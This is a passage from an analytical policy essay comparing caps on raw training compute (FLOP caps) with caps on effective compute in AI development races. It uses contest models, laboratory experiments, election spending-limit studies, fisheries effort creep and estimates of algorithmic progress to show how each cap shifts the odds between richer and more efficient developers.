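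The strict cap also levelled the odds less than predicted. The average bids and payoffs imply that the stronger players' share of wins fell from about 78% to 65%, rather than to the predicted 50%. Their average payoff fell from 107 to 91, compared with a predicted fall from 120 to 61. If companies behaved like these players, A would still lose from an effective-compute cap, but by much less than in equilibrium.

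The main reason is that many players didn't bid the cap. Over all 40 rounds, the stronger players bid exactly 29 about 84% of the time, while the weaker ones did so 68% of the time and bid zero 22% of the time. Bidding the cap was the weaker players' best choice given how others played, but it was worth only about 6 Talers on average, so they lost little by bidding zero.

The players also did not randomise as the theory requires, because their bids depended on what they and their opponents had done in the previous round. Even the stronger players sometimes bid zero, although almost any small bid would have earned them more. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues rule out dislike of losses as an explanation and think it more likely that players reasoned only a step or two ahead about what their opponents would do.

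The experiment is good evidence that a cap can encourage a weaker contestant even when people play imperfectly. It is much less informative about how far a cap would shift the odds between AI companies. A company has expert advisers and may calculate better than a student with a few euros at stake, but it cannot practise the same race for 40 rounds, and it doesn't know its rival's efficiency or exactly what winning is worth. The laboratory software also prevented students from exceeding the cap or competing in any other way, so their behaviour doesn't show how companies would respond to a limit they could evade.

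## Rivals with more money, and contests decided partly by chance

In the contests so far, developers A and B valued the prize equally and paid the same price for each operation, and whichever had more effective compute won. Under those assumptions, a FLOP cap made A's victory almost certain. These assumptions don't fit AI very well. Some developers can raise far more money than others, and customers do not all switch to the model trained with slightly more effective compute. When the assumptions are relaxed, a FLOP cap can also make a contest more equal, depending on which developer has more money.

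### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, the odds depend on the ratio of the developers' effective compute:

A's odds of winning = (A's effective compute / B's effective compute)^*r*

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so odds of 3 mean a 75% chance of winning. The exponent *r* sets how strongly effective compute affects the result. At *r* = 1, a developer with twice its rival's effective compute has odds of 2, as if each unit were a ticket in a draw. At *r* = 0.5, it needs four times its rival's effective compute for the same odds. The calculations assume that *r* is no more than 1. At higher values, a weak developer may prefer to stay out of the contest, and as *r* grows very large the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

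Without a cap, each developer has to decide how many operations to perform. Let *p* be A's chance of winning.

1. One more operation raises A's chance by *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the number of operations A already performs. The benefit of each extra operation therefore shrinks as the run grows.
2. A stops when that extra chance, multiplied by the value of the prize, is worth no more than the operation costs. Its run is then *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (A's prize value / A's cost per operation).
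3. B's chance is 1 − *p*, so the same reasoning gives B a run of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (B's prize value / B's cost per operation).
4. Dividing one run by the other cancels everything except the two ratios of prize value to cost.

Call a developer's ratio of prize value to cost its means, and let *w* be A's means divided by B's. A developer has greater means if it has more to gain from winning, or if it can finance compute more cheaply. In equilibrium A performs *w* times as many operations as B, whatever their algorithms. Efficiency then multiplies this ratio, and the odds follow directly:

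| Rule | A's operations relative to B's | A's odds |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | *w* | (*kw*)^*r* |
| FLOP cap that binds both | 1 | *k*^*r* |
| Effective-compute cap that binds both | 1/*k* | 1 |

The same odds apply if the developers have fixed budgets, with A's *w* times as large, and spend all the money they are allowed to.

A FLOP cap therefore removes the inequality of means and leaves the inequality of efficiency. An effective-compute cap removes both. If the developers have equal means, as in the earlier examples, a FLOP cap doesn't change the odds at all. With *k* = 2, a prize of 100, a cost of 1 per operation and *r* = 1, the results are:

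| Rule | A's operations | B's operations | A's chance | Total outlay | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 22 | 22 | 67% | 44 | 44 | 11 |
| FLOP cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 40 | 47 | 13 |
| Effective-compute cap of 40 | 20 | 23 | 63% | 43 | 43 | 14 |
| Effective-compute cap of 20 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 |

A FLOP cap of 40, which nearly shut B out of the all-pay auction, has no effect here because neither developer wants to perform more than 22 operations. The cap of 20 saves both a little money. B keeps its one-in-three chance because A cannot guarantee a win by slightly exceeding B's limit.

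The effective-compute cap also has a milder effect than before. A cap of 40 restricts only A, and the odds become even only when the cap is 25 or lower. Neither version raises total spending, whereas in the all-pay auction an effective-compute cap of 40 raised it from 50 to 60.

### When the richer developer is also the more efficient one

Suppose A's algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as B's and A can afford four times as much compute. With *r* = 1 and no cap, A's odds of winning are 1.5 × 4 = 6, or an 86% chance. A FLOP cap that binds both developers reduces the odds to 1.5, or a 60% chance, while an effective-compute cap that binds both makes the odds even.

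In this case the FLOP cap alone removes most of A's lead, because most of that lead comes from money. The second cap takes A only from 60% to 50%, and a regulator might reasonably doubt that this is worth the trouble of measuring every developer's efficiency.

Now suppose A has much better algorithms, with *k* = 3, but B can afford five times as much compute. With no cap, A's odds are 3 to 5, a 37.5% chance of winning. A FLOP cap removes B's extra operations but leaves A three times as efficient, so A's chance doubles to 75%. The cap makes A the favourite and the contest more unequal, since the favourite's chance rises from 62.5% to 75%.

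| Case | Sensitivity *r* | A's chance, no cap | FLOP cap | Effective-compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A richer and more efficient (*k* = 1.5, *w* = 4) | 1 | 86% | 60% | 50% |
| A richer and more efficient (*k* = 1.5, *w* = 4) | 0.5 | 71% | 55% | 50% |
| B five times richer (*k* = 3, *w* = 0.2) | 1 | 37.5% | 75% | 50% |
| B five times richer (*k* = 3, *w* = 0.2) | 0.5 | 44% | 63% | 50% |

Lower sensitivity brings every figure closer to 50% but does not change the direction of any effect.

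In general, a FLOP cap that binds both developers makes the odds more unequal when B is richer than A, but by a factor of less than *k*². It puts A ahead of a rival that would otherwise lead when B is richer by a factor of more than *k*. For *k* = 3, those thresholds are 9 and 3. A's chance under the cap is always 75% at *r* = 1, so the effect depends on where A started:

| B's means relative to A's | A's chance, no cap | Effect of the FLOP cap |
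|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 92% | A's lead shrinks |
| Twice | 60% | A's lead grows |
| 5 times | 37.5% | A overtakes B, and the gap widens |
| 20 times | 13% | A overtakes B, and the gap narrows |

These figures assume that the cap is strict enough to bind both developers. A looser cap restricts only the richer one. If B's means are 500 and A's are 100, with *k* = 3, the contest changes gradually as the cap falls:

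| FLOP cap | A's operations | B's operations | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 117 | 37.5% |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| 40 | 23 | 40 | 63% |
| 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75% |

At a cap of 75, B's extra compute exactly offsets A's better algorithms, and the FLOP cap gives the same result as an effective-compute cap of 75. A lower FLOP cap favors A. Below 18.75 the odds stop changing, because both developers are at the limit. A regulator could in principle get even odds from a plain limit on operations, but would have to know both *k* and *w* to set it.

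### The same reversal in an all-pay auction

In the all-pay auction, the advantage switches suddenly. Let *k* = 2, let the prize be worth 100 to A and 300 to B, and let each operation cost either developer 1. A will never spend more than 100, which buys 200 units of effective compute. B can beat that with slightly more than 200 operations and still make a profit of almost 100, so B is the favourite despite its worse algorithms.

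This remains true under any FLOP cap above 200. If the cap is below 200, B can no longer exceed the highest level A is willing to reach, and A can always exceed B's limit for half the price.

| Rule | A's chance | Total expected outlay | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 33% | 133 | 0 | 100 |
| FLOP cap just under 200 | 67% | 167 | About 0 | 0 |
| FLOP cap of 100 | 92% | 67 | 50 | 0 |
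| FLOP cap of 40 | 99% | 23 | 80 | 0 |
| Effective-compute cap of 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 110 |

Pastine and Pastine found the same switch for lobbyists. B has strong reasons to oppose the FLOP cap, which eliminates its profit, but would prefer the effective-compute cap of 40 to no cap.

The results of the two kinds of contest differ most when A has both advantages. With *k* = 1.5 again and the prize worth 400 to A and 100 to B, a FLOP cap of 20 cuts A's chance of winning the lottery contest from 86% to 60%. In the all-pay auction, the same cap raises A's chance from 92% to more than 99%, because A can win without most of its money and the cap stops B from taking risks with larger runs. So whether a FLOP cap helps the weaker developer in this case depends on how decisive a small lead is.

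### Are the richest developers also the most efficient?

Compute is very unevenly divided between countries. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the two countries shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of about six, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten.

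Several American developers share the American chips, so a national total isn't the right value of *w* for a race between two companies. Parrack puts the ratio of one leading US developer's compute to a Chinese counterpart's at about 3.5. That figure covers all of each company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, so the ratio for a single training run could be quite different.

Developers with little compute might make up for it with better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways they might overcome a tenfold shortage, which is roughly what they face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

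A developer with less money can try to compete by inventing better algorithms faster. Scarce compute does push developers to use it efficiently, and a company with small training runs risks less by trying an untested method. But finding out whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Rich companies can also attract talent with higher pay. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

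A developer with less money can also copy what the leaders have found. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But a rich developer can likewise read a poor one's papers and study its open models. Even a developer that learned every secret on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train a new model.

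The last is to train on the outputs of stronger models, which helps the trailing developer much more than the leader. The gain is hard to estimate. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, they improved as much on a test of graduate-level science as they would have with several times the pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test as much as with orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, the method reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Overall, it concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't close the gap.

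That conclusion concerns who leads without a cap. Under a FLOP cap, the shortage no longer matters, but any remaining efficiency gained from a rival's models does. Suppose a Chinese developer is more efficient than a US developer that has 3.5 times its resources. By the condition above, a FLOP cap would make the odds more unequal only if the Chinese developer was more than √3.5, or about 1.9, times as efficient. Several-fold savings from training on others' outputs could exceed that threshold, unless the US developer's own algorithms were good enough to offset them.

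The lag between models suggests a smaller difference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, the frontier's effective compute grows 30-fold a year, or about 3.1-fold in four months. A developer with 3.5 times less compute and equally good algorithms would therefore be about four months behind. This calculation is crude because it treats total compute as a guide to training compute, but it suggests that algorithms explain little of the lag. Astral Codex Ten likewise argues that efficiency has little effect on the US–China race, since one country's advances soon spread to the other.

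If the two developers are indeed about equally efficient, a FLOP cap that bound both would remove nearly all of the American company's advantage in the lottery contest, reducing its chance of winning from 78% to 50%. If the American company were instead 1.5 times as efficient, perhaps because the leaders keep their best methods secret, its chance would fall from 84% to 60%.

Many observers think some rich developers are inefficient too. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. A commenter on MIRI's study of catch-up progress wrote that xAI, with Grok 3, and Meta, with Llama 3.1-405B, are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. By contrast, the regression by Mertens and colleagues ranks xAI slightly above OpenAI in efficiency, but with very wide margins of error. If the observers are right, a FLOP cap would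 hurt a company like xAI most, since it would lose the advantage of having more money and still have worse algorithms.

Developers' financial means can also change faster than a regulator could revise a cap. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, *w* between the two companies would shift by a third in a year.

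### Evidence from election spending limits

Elections are among the few contests where researchers can observe what happens when a government limits spending. Candidates differ in means (how easily they raise money) and in efficiency (how many votes they get from each unit of spending). A spending limit applies equally to every candidate, as a FLOP cap does to every developer.

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, studied a Brazilian law that limited spending in the 2016 mayoral elections. The limit was 100,000 reais or 70% of the most any candidate in the municipality had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. Because the two parts of the rule were adjusted differently for inflation, the limit jumped from about 108,000 reais in municipalities where the top spender in 2012 had spent just under 142,857 to about 134,000 in those where the top spender had spent just over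 that amount. Municipalities on either side of this threshold were otherwise similar, so comparing them shows the effect of a limit about a quarter higher.

The higher limit raised the re-election rate by 11 percentage points, from a base of 23%, among sitting mayors who were eligible to run again. The vote share of those who did run rose by 6.6 points. Incumbents spent about 10,000 reais more on average under the higher limit, while their challengers' combined spending hardly changed. The lower limit attracted about 9% more candidates, and the average candidate was less wealthy. The published version of *Money and Politics* (2022) also found that stricter limits reduce re-election rates and attract more candidates.

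To separate money from efficiency, Avis and colleagues fitted a lottery contest to the data, with one number for each candidate's cost of raising money and another for the effectiveness of their spending. Incumbents raised money more cheaply and would also have been the most likely to win if everyone had spent the same. They correspond to developer A with *k* and *w* both above 1, and the stricter limit hurt them, as the lottery contest predicts.

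The all-pay auction model predicts the opposite for a contestant with both advantages. Pastine and Pastine used their model to suggest that a spending limit might help a large party with many loyal voters against a smaller one. The Brazilian result is evidence against applying that prediction to mayoral elections, where support seems to respond to money more gradually than the model assumes.

Among candidates in general, Avis and colleagues found a pattern closer to the case of a rich but inefficient B. The candidates who raised money most cheaply would tend to get fewer votes if everyone spent equally. In simulations, raising the limit made the winner more likely to be a good fundraiser and less likely to be popular for reasons other than spending. This supports the idea that an equal limit can change who wins, but the evidence depends on the fitted model. The model assumes *r* = 1, so the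 study does not measure how decisive spending is.

Much of a lower spending limit's effect on incumbents comes from new entrants. In the simulations, lowering the limit from 100,000 to 50,000 reais reduced the average incumbent's vote share by 6 points, but by only 3 when no new candidates could enter. Training a frontier AI model requires far more resources than running a mayoral campaign, which makes entry harder, so the smaller figure is probably the better comparison for a two-developer race. Some smaller companies might still enter if a FLOP cap were low enough for them to reach.

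British elections provide a longer record. Fouirnaies (2018), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, collected spending data for more than 58,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2010. A formula set each constituency's spending limit based on its number of voters and whether it was a county or a borough, and several reforms cut the limits more in counties than in boroughs. Fouirnaies compared how elections in the two kinds of constituency changed afterwards, allowing for changes in the number of voters and for national trends.

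Raising the limit by £100,000, in 2018 prices, increased incumbents' share of spending by about 13 percentage points and their share of the vote by about 15. It also reduced the number of candidates by 0.3 or 0.4. These effects look large partly because £100,000 is more than two and a half times the average limit. For a £10,000 increase, the gain in incumbents' vote share scales down to about 1.5 points.

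A separate test compared the same candidates before and after they held office. Incumbency added about 2.5 points to their vote share on average, and about 2 points more for each additional £100,000 of permitted spending. These effects are much smaller than the 15-point effect, which suggests that higher limits mostly helped incumbents for reasons other than the office itself, perhaps because strong candidates are more likely to be incumbents. The British study also has a weaker design than the Brazilian one. MPs justified the cuts by citing better transport and communications in the counties, which might have affected elections there directly, although the results still hold when Fouirnaies allows for separate trends in counties and boroughs.

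Spending limits often don't bind. According to an article from CEPR, a network of economists, British candidates spent 75% of the legal maximum on average between 1885 and 1911 but only a third of it in recent years. Brazil's limits also did not bind in most municipalities, so the measured effects probably understate the effect of a limit that binds everyone in a contest.

French evidence is less favourable to spending limits. Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, compared places on either side of a population threshold above which candidates face spending limits and can have their expenses reimbursed. Incumbents did worse above the threshold in departmental elections, but the researchers found no such effects in municipal elections. They attribute the departmental result to the reimbursement. On their account, funding poorer candidates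 did more to level the contest than limiting what richer ones could spend.

A limit also pushes money and effort towards whatever it doesn't cover. Brazilian candidates under the lower limit were more likely to campaign on Facebook, posted more often and got more reactions. Avis and colleagues looked for similar shifts into party spending and gifts in kind, but found none.

Their model allows for such substitutes, so it can be used to estimate how far they might undo a FLOP cap. Take the earlier case in which A is 1.5 times as efficient and has four times B's means, and suppose a FLOP cap of 10 binds both. Each developer can also buy an uncapped input that is half as productive as training, such as extra data work or more computing when the AI model answers questions. B doesn't find this input worth the price, but A buys a lot of it. A's chance of winning is then 82%, compared with 60% under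 the cap without the substitute and 86% with no cap.

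## Who gains as algorithms improve under a fixed cap

The contests so far held each developer's algorithms fixed. In practice, algorithms improve severalfold a year, so the same numerical cap soon affects the race differently. Who gains depends on whether an improvement reaches every developer, only the leader, or only the one behind.

Comparing the race before and after an improvement requires a reference method that doesn't change. Here it is the method B was using when the cap took effect, so A starts with an efficiency of 2 and B with 1. As before, the prize is 100, an operation costs 1, and the developer with more effective compute wins. The formulas from the earlier sections then give these results for caps of 40:

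| Change | Cap | A's chance | A's expected profit | B's expected profit | Total outlay | Best model's average effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FLOP | 96% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 32.5 |
| None | Effective-compute | 50% | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Both double their efficiency | FLOP | 96% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 65 |
| Both double their efficiency | Effective-compute | 50% | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
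| Only A doubles | FLOP | 98% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Only A doubles | Effective-compute | 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B doubles and draws level | FLOP | 50% | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| B doubles and draws level | Effective-compute | 50% | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

### When everyone improves

If A and B both double their algorithmic efficiency, their odds under a FLOP cap don't change. A still gets twice as much effective compute as B from each operation, wins 96% of the time and expects a profit of 80. But every run now yields twice as much effective compute as before, so the best model improves without anyone breaking the cap.

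If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations can match, after three years, a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improved. They would probably also have to restrict research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

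A FLOP cap would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms accounted for a little over half of the yearly rise in frontier capability. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate after a cap froze training compute, capability would rise about half as fast as before.

Under an effective-compute cap of 40, the best model stays at 40, and better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train it. B needs 20 operations rather than 40, and A needs 10 rather than 20, so both earn more.

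Shared progress can also make an effective-compute cap bind when it previously had no effect. Under a cap of 60, A wins 75% of the time, as it would with no cap. Once both efficiencies double, B can reach 60 with 30 operations. That costs less than half the value of the prize, so both developers train to the cap every time and each wins half the time. B's expected profit rises from zero to 20, while A's falls from 50 to 35.

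The odds change as soon as both developers are more than 1.2 times as efficient as they were, which takes about two months if efficiency triples each year. A therefore has a strong reason for secrecy. If A discovered the technique that doubled efficiency, its expected profit would be 75 if it kept the technique to itself and 35 if it shared it with B. If A also shared it with a third developer almost as efficient as B, that developer would train to the cap too, and A's expected profit would fall to 18.

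### When only A improves

If A alone doubles its efficiency under the FLOP cap of 40, its chance of winning rises from 96% to 98% and its expected profit from 80 to 90. Most of the gain comes from lower spending, because A now needs only 10 operations to pass B's limit.

The best model does not improve, because A has no reason to go further beyond B's reach. This assumes that the prize is fixed. If a larger lead were valuable enough for A to use its full allowance, the same algorithmic improvement would raise the best model's effective compute from 80 to 160.

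Under the effective-compute cap, A's improvement also halves the operations it needs, from 20 to 10, and raises its expected profit by 10. A's chance of winning remains 50%, and B is unaffected.

### When B catches up

Under a FLOP cap, B gains very little from becoming more efficient until it matches its rival. If B's efficiency rises from 1 to 1.5, its chance of winning increases from 4% to 6%, but its expected profit is still zero. When B matches its rival, its chance of winning jumps to 50%, as described earlier, and its expected profit rises to 10. If B then moves slightly ahead, its expected profit rises to about 60.

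A's expected profit starts falling well before B catches up, because A has to train larger models to keep B from matching it. It falls from 80 to about 60 by the time B has almost caught up, then drops to 10 when they are level. B's progress also improves the best model, since A responds with larger training runs and, once they are level, both developers use their full allowance.

Under the effective-compute cap of 40, B's expected profit rises from 10 to 23 at an efficiency of 1.5 and to 30 at an efficiency of 2. A's expected profit stays at 30 throughout. A could therefore share its methods with B without losing expected profit, whereas it would lose 70 by sharing them under the FLOP cap. However, the three-developer example shows that sharing with everyone could still bring in new rivals.

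### The reward for better algorithms

These examples suggest that the two caps give developers different reasons to do research. With *C* and *M* set at the same number, below half the value of the prize, the more efficient developer's expected profit is:

- no cap: *v* − *v*/*k*
- FLOP cap: *v* − *C*/*k*
- effective-compute cap: *v*/2 − *M*/*k*

Here *M* is the number of operations that the less efficient developer needs to reach the cap.

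A developer that already leads gains the same amount from widening its lead under either cap. If A goes from twice B's efficiency to four times, it gains 10 with either cap set at 40, compared with 25 if there is no cap. Both caps weaken A's incentive to widen its lead because they leave it with fewer operations to save.

If A is ahead at all, it wins almost every time under the FLOP cap, but only half the time under the effective-compute cap. Even a very small lead therefore increases A's expected winnings by about half of the prize under the FLOP cap. With no cap, such a lead adds almost nothing.

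A FLOP cap could thus move the race from training to research. Suppose two equally efficient developers compete to find a technique that would give one of them a tiny lead. Under a FLOP cap of 40, the one that finds it can expect a profit of about 60 and the other gets nothing. If this research race is also an all-pay auction, the two will together spend 60 on it, on average. They will then spend about 40 on training. The total, 100, is what they would have spent on training alone without a cap.

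If the prize grows with the size of the lead, doubling A's efficiency is no longer worth the same to A under both caps. In the earlier example, where the winner gets an extra 0.75 for each unit of effective compute by which it leads, the doubling adds 60 to A's profit under the FLOP cap of 40. It still adds only 10 under the effective-compute cap, because neither developer can get ahead of the other.

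The lottery contest removes the sudden jump at equality. A cap of 40 would not bind in that contest, so the next table uses caps of 10. It shows how one developer's expected profit changes with its efficiency when its rival's efficiency stays at 1. An effective-compute cap of 10 gives the same results in both contests because both developers always train to the cap.

| Developer's efficiency | FLOP cap, all-pay auction | FLOP cap, lottery | Effective-compute cap, either contest |
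|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 42 | 41 |
| 2 | 95 | 57 | 45 |

A developer that moves from level with its rival to 10% ahead gains 51 in the all-pay auction and about 2 in the lottery. In the lottery, a developer that is behind also benefits from each improvement that narrows the gap, so it has a reason to keep improving its algorithms even if it never expects to lead. The FLOP cap still rewards research more than the effective-compute cap does, because under it better algorithms raise the chance of winning as well as saving operations.

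### Access and performance

The question of who gains from efficiency also arises without a cap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, looked at how much AI performance a developer gets for its money, which depends on both hardware prices and algorithms. They describe two effects of an improvement:

- The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
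- The performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with a given budget, including the developers with the largest budgets.

The second effect explains why cheaper training need not help smaller developers catch up. In their main example, a large company is the first to afford a new capability. A mid-sized company reaches it later and an individual later still, but by then the large company has something better. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In their data, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, while most of the progress at the frontier came from using more compute.

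A FLOP cap leaves both effects in place but removes the large company's main advantage. Every developer can still do more with each operation, but one at the cap cannot use more operations, and others can catch up in compute as hardware gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the number of operations available per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, the cost of 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $70 million in 2024, would fall to about $18 million by 2028. Once several developers can afford to reach the cap, they differ only in algorithmic efficiency.

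Those differences could last. The basic model assumes that every developer benefits equally from a new technique, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this holds in practice. Large companies can attract leading researchers and have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Techniques now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks or someone else discovers the same thing.

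An effective-compute cap keeps the access effect but stops the performance effect at *M*. This resembles what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where further improvement is no longer useful. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later gains meant little and smaller developers could catch up. Leaders may still keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, perhaps by building the model into products people already use.

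A cap may also reduce the time available to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter these capabilities first and recommend building defences before others catch up. A cap that brings developers level would leave less time for this, although it might also delay when those capabilities arrive.

### Whether a cap would slow research

The examples above assume that algorithms keep improving under a cap. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow that improvement.

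Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the original paper. The total for the Transformer was only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, although the tests may need many chips.

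Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett's full list gives the following counts:

| Limit on operations per innovation | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 24 of 36 |
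| 10²³ | 29 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 of 36 |

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The cap in the last row, 10²⁴, is the lowest strict limit on training in the international proposals described earlier, and it would not have prevented any of these innovations. A limit on individual training runs would restrict research even less, since many of the totals include several runs.

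That could change as research uses more compute. Among innovations that required a significant number of operations, the total number used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to slow progress.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method works in larger models. They also exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Research may therefore need more compute than the table shows. But researchers had little reason to save compute when it was plentiful. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test.

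A larger problem is that the table gives every innovation equal weight, even though two of the 36, the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The Transformer would have been possible under every limit in the table, but Chinchilla took 1.05 × 10²³ operations and would have narrowly exceeded a limit of 10²³.

Both advances help more in larger runs, so Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress. If so, freezing training compute would slow that progress even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate, and the earlier estimate that capability would rise at half its former speed is probably too high.

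*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats research differently from Barnett. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on how advanced algorithms already are and how much compute goes into experiments, with no separate role for researchers. If new ideas get harder to find, efficiency grows more slowly once experimental compute stops growing. Giving researchers no separate role is partly a simplification, so the model is not strong evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

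Even if compute is the bottleneck, a cap on individual training runs would not necessarily slow research, because a developer could use the chips it no longer needs for one huge run to do more experiments. Slowing research by restricting compute would require a limit on total compute or on experiments. Limiting each company's research budget might backfire. In some contests, such limits can raise total spending, which Che and Gale suggest might bring innovations sooner.

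AI models can now do some of the research themselves, so better algorithms produce a better model, which helps find still better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong this feedback loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human labour, which is close to the situation under a FLOP cap.

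One estimate measures capability with an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimate of the actual figure relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold.

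Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the effect of each point is growing. Their result suggests that algorithmic progress would not yet accelerate under a FLOP cap, though it might later. If it did, the developer with the best model might also improve its algorithms fastest, and *k* would rise. An effective-compute cap would weaken the loop by limiting how capable the models could become, at least through pretraining. Developers could still improve the models in ways the cap did not measure.

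### Limits on fishing effort

Fisheries offer a much longer record of what happens when efficiency improves under limits on inputs. Many fisheries managers limit the days or hours that boats may fish. This resembles a FLOP cap because a boat with better equipment can catch more in the same time.

Fisheries scientists distinguish between nominal and effective effort. Nominal effort measures inputs. For example, *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* calculates it by multiplying a fleet's engine power by its days at sea and by the share of boats that are active. Effective effort adjusts this figure for fishing power, which is how well a boat catches fish compared with a standard boat. Nominal effort corresponds to raw compute, fishing power to algorithmic efficiency, and effective effort to effective compute.

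Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of how quickly fishing power grows. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) reports that most were between 2% and 4% a year. The University of British Columbia, where Palomares and Pauly work, puts the average at 2%, a rate that doubles a fleet's fishing power in 35 years. Ten boats could then catch as much as twenty did before, if fish were equally plentiful. Managers usually ignore this growth when they decide how long boats may fish.

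The estimated growth rate depends on the length of the study. Palomares and Pauly's formula gives about 4.2% a year for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a hundred-year one. They suggest that researchers often publish short studies to correct for a powerful new technology, which makes growth look unusually fast. Hoyle adds that long studies tend to miss some improvements, such as new equipment on old boats and crews' growing knowledge, so the lower figure is probably an underestimate.

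Much of the improvement from a new technology comes from learning to use it. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite navigation alone raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter, which displays the boat's position on a chart, the gain was 7% in the first year and 12% by the third. A developer's efficiency might likewise keep rising after a ban on new algorithms, as its staff learned to use the existing ones better.

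Strict rules can nevertheless hold technology back. Hoyle cites a study which found that the law prevented almost all innovation in Dutch herring fisheries for more than 300 years, from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. This gives some support to Scher and colleagues' proposal to combine a compute cap with restrictions on research. But changes to a few lines of code are much harder for an inspector to notice than a new kind of net.

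The fishing studies show that efficiency keeps growing in regulated industries, but not that limits on effort cause the growth. Fishing power also rises without such limits, since any owner can profit from a better boat.

The fisheries comparison is also weak because algorithmic efficiency can grow much faster than fishing efficiency. A fisheries manager who ignored a 2% annual gain would be off by about 10% after five years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a regulator who ignored it for five years would be off by a factor of more than 240.

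Fishing boats compete for a stock of fish that shrinks when they catch too many. By 2012 the world's fleets caught less per unit of engine power and time than in 1950, despite better technology, because fish had become scarcer. Training an AI model doesn't use up the capability available to other developers, so no similar depletion would offset efficiency gains under a FLOP cap.

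## Adjusting compute allowances for efficiency

A regulator can keep counting operations and still account for efficiency if it adjusts the limits as algorithms change. It could lower the limit for everyone, give each developer its own limit, make developers share their algorithms, or restrict research into better ones.

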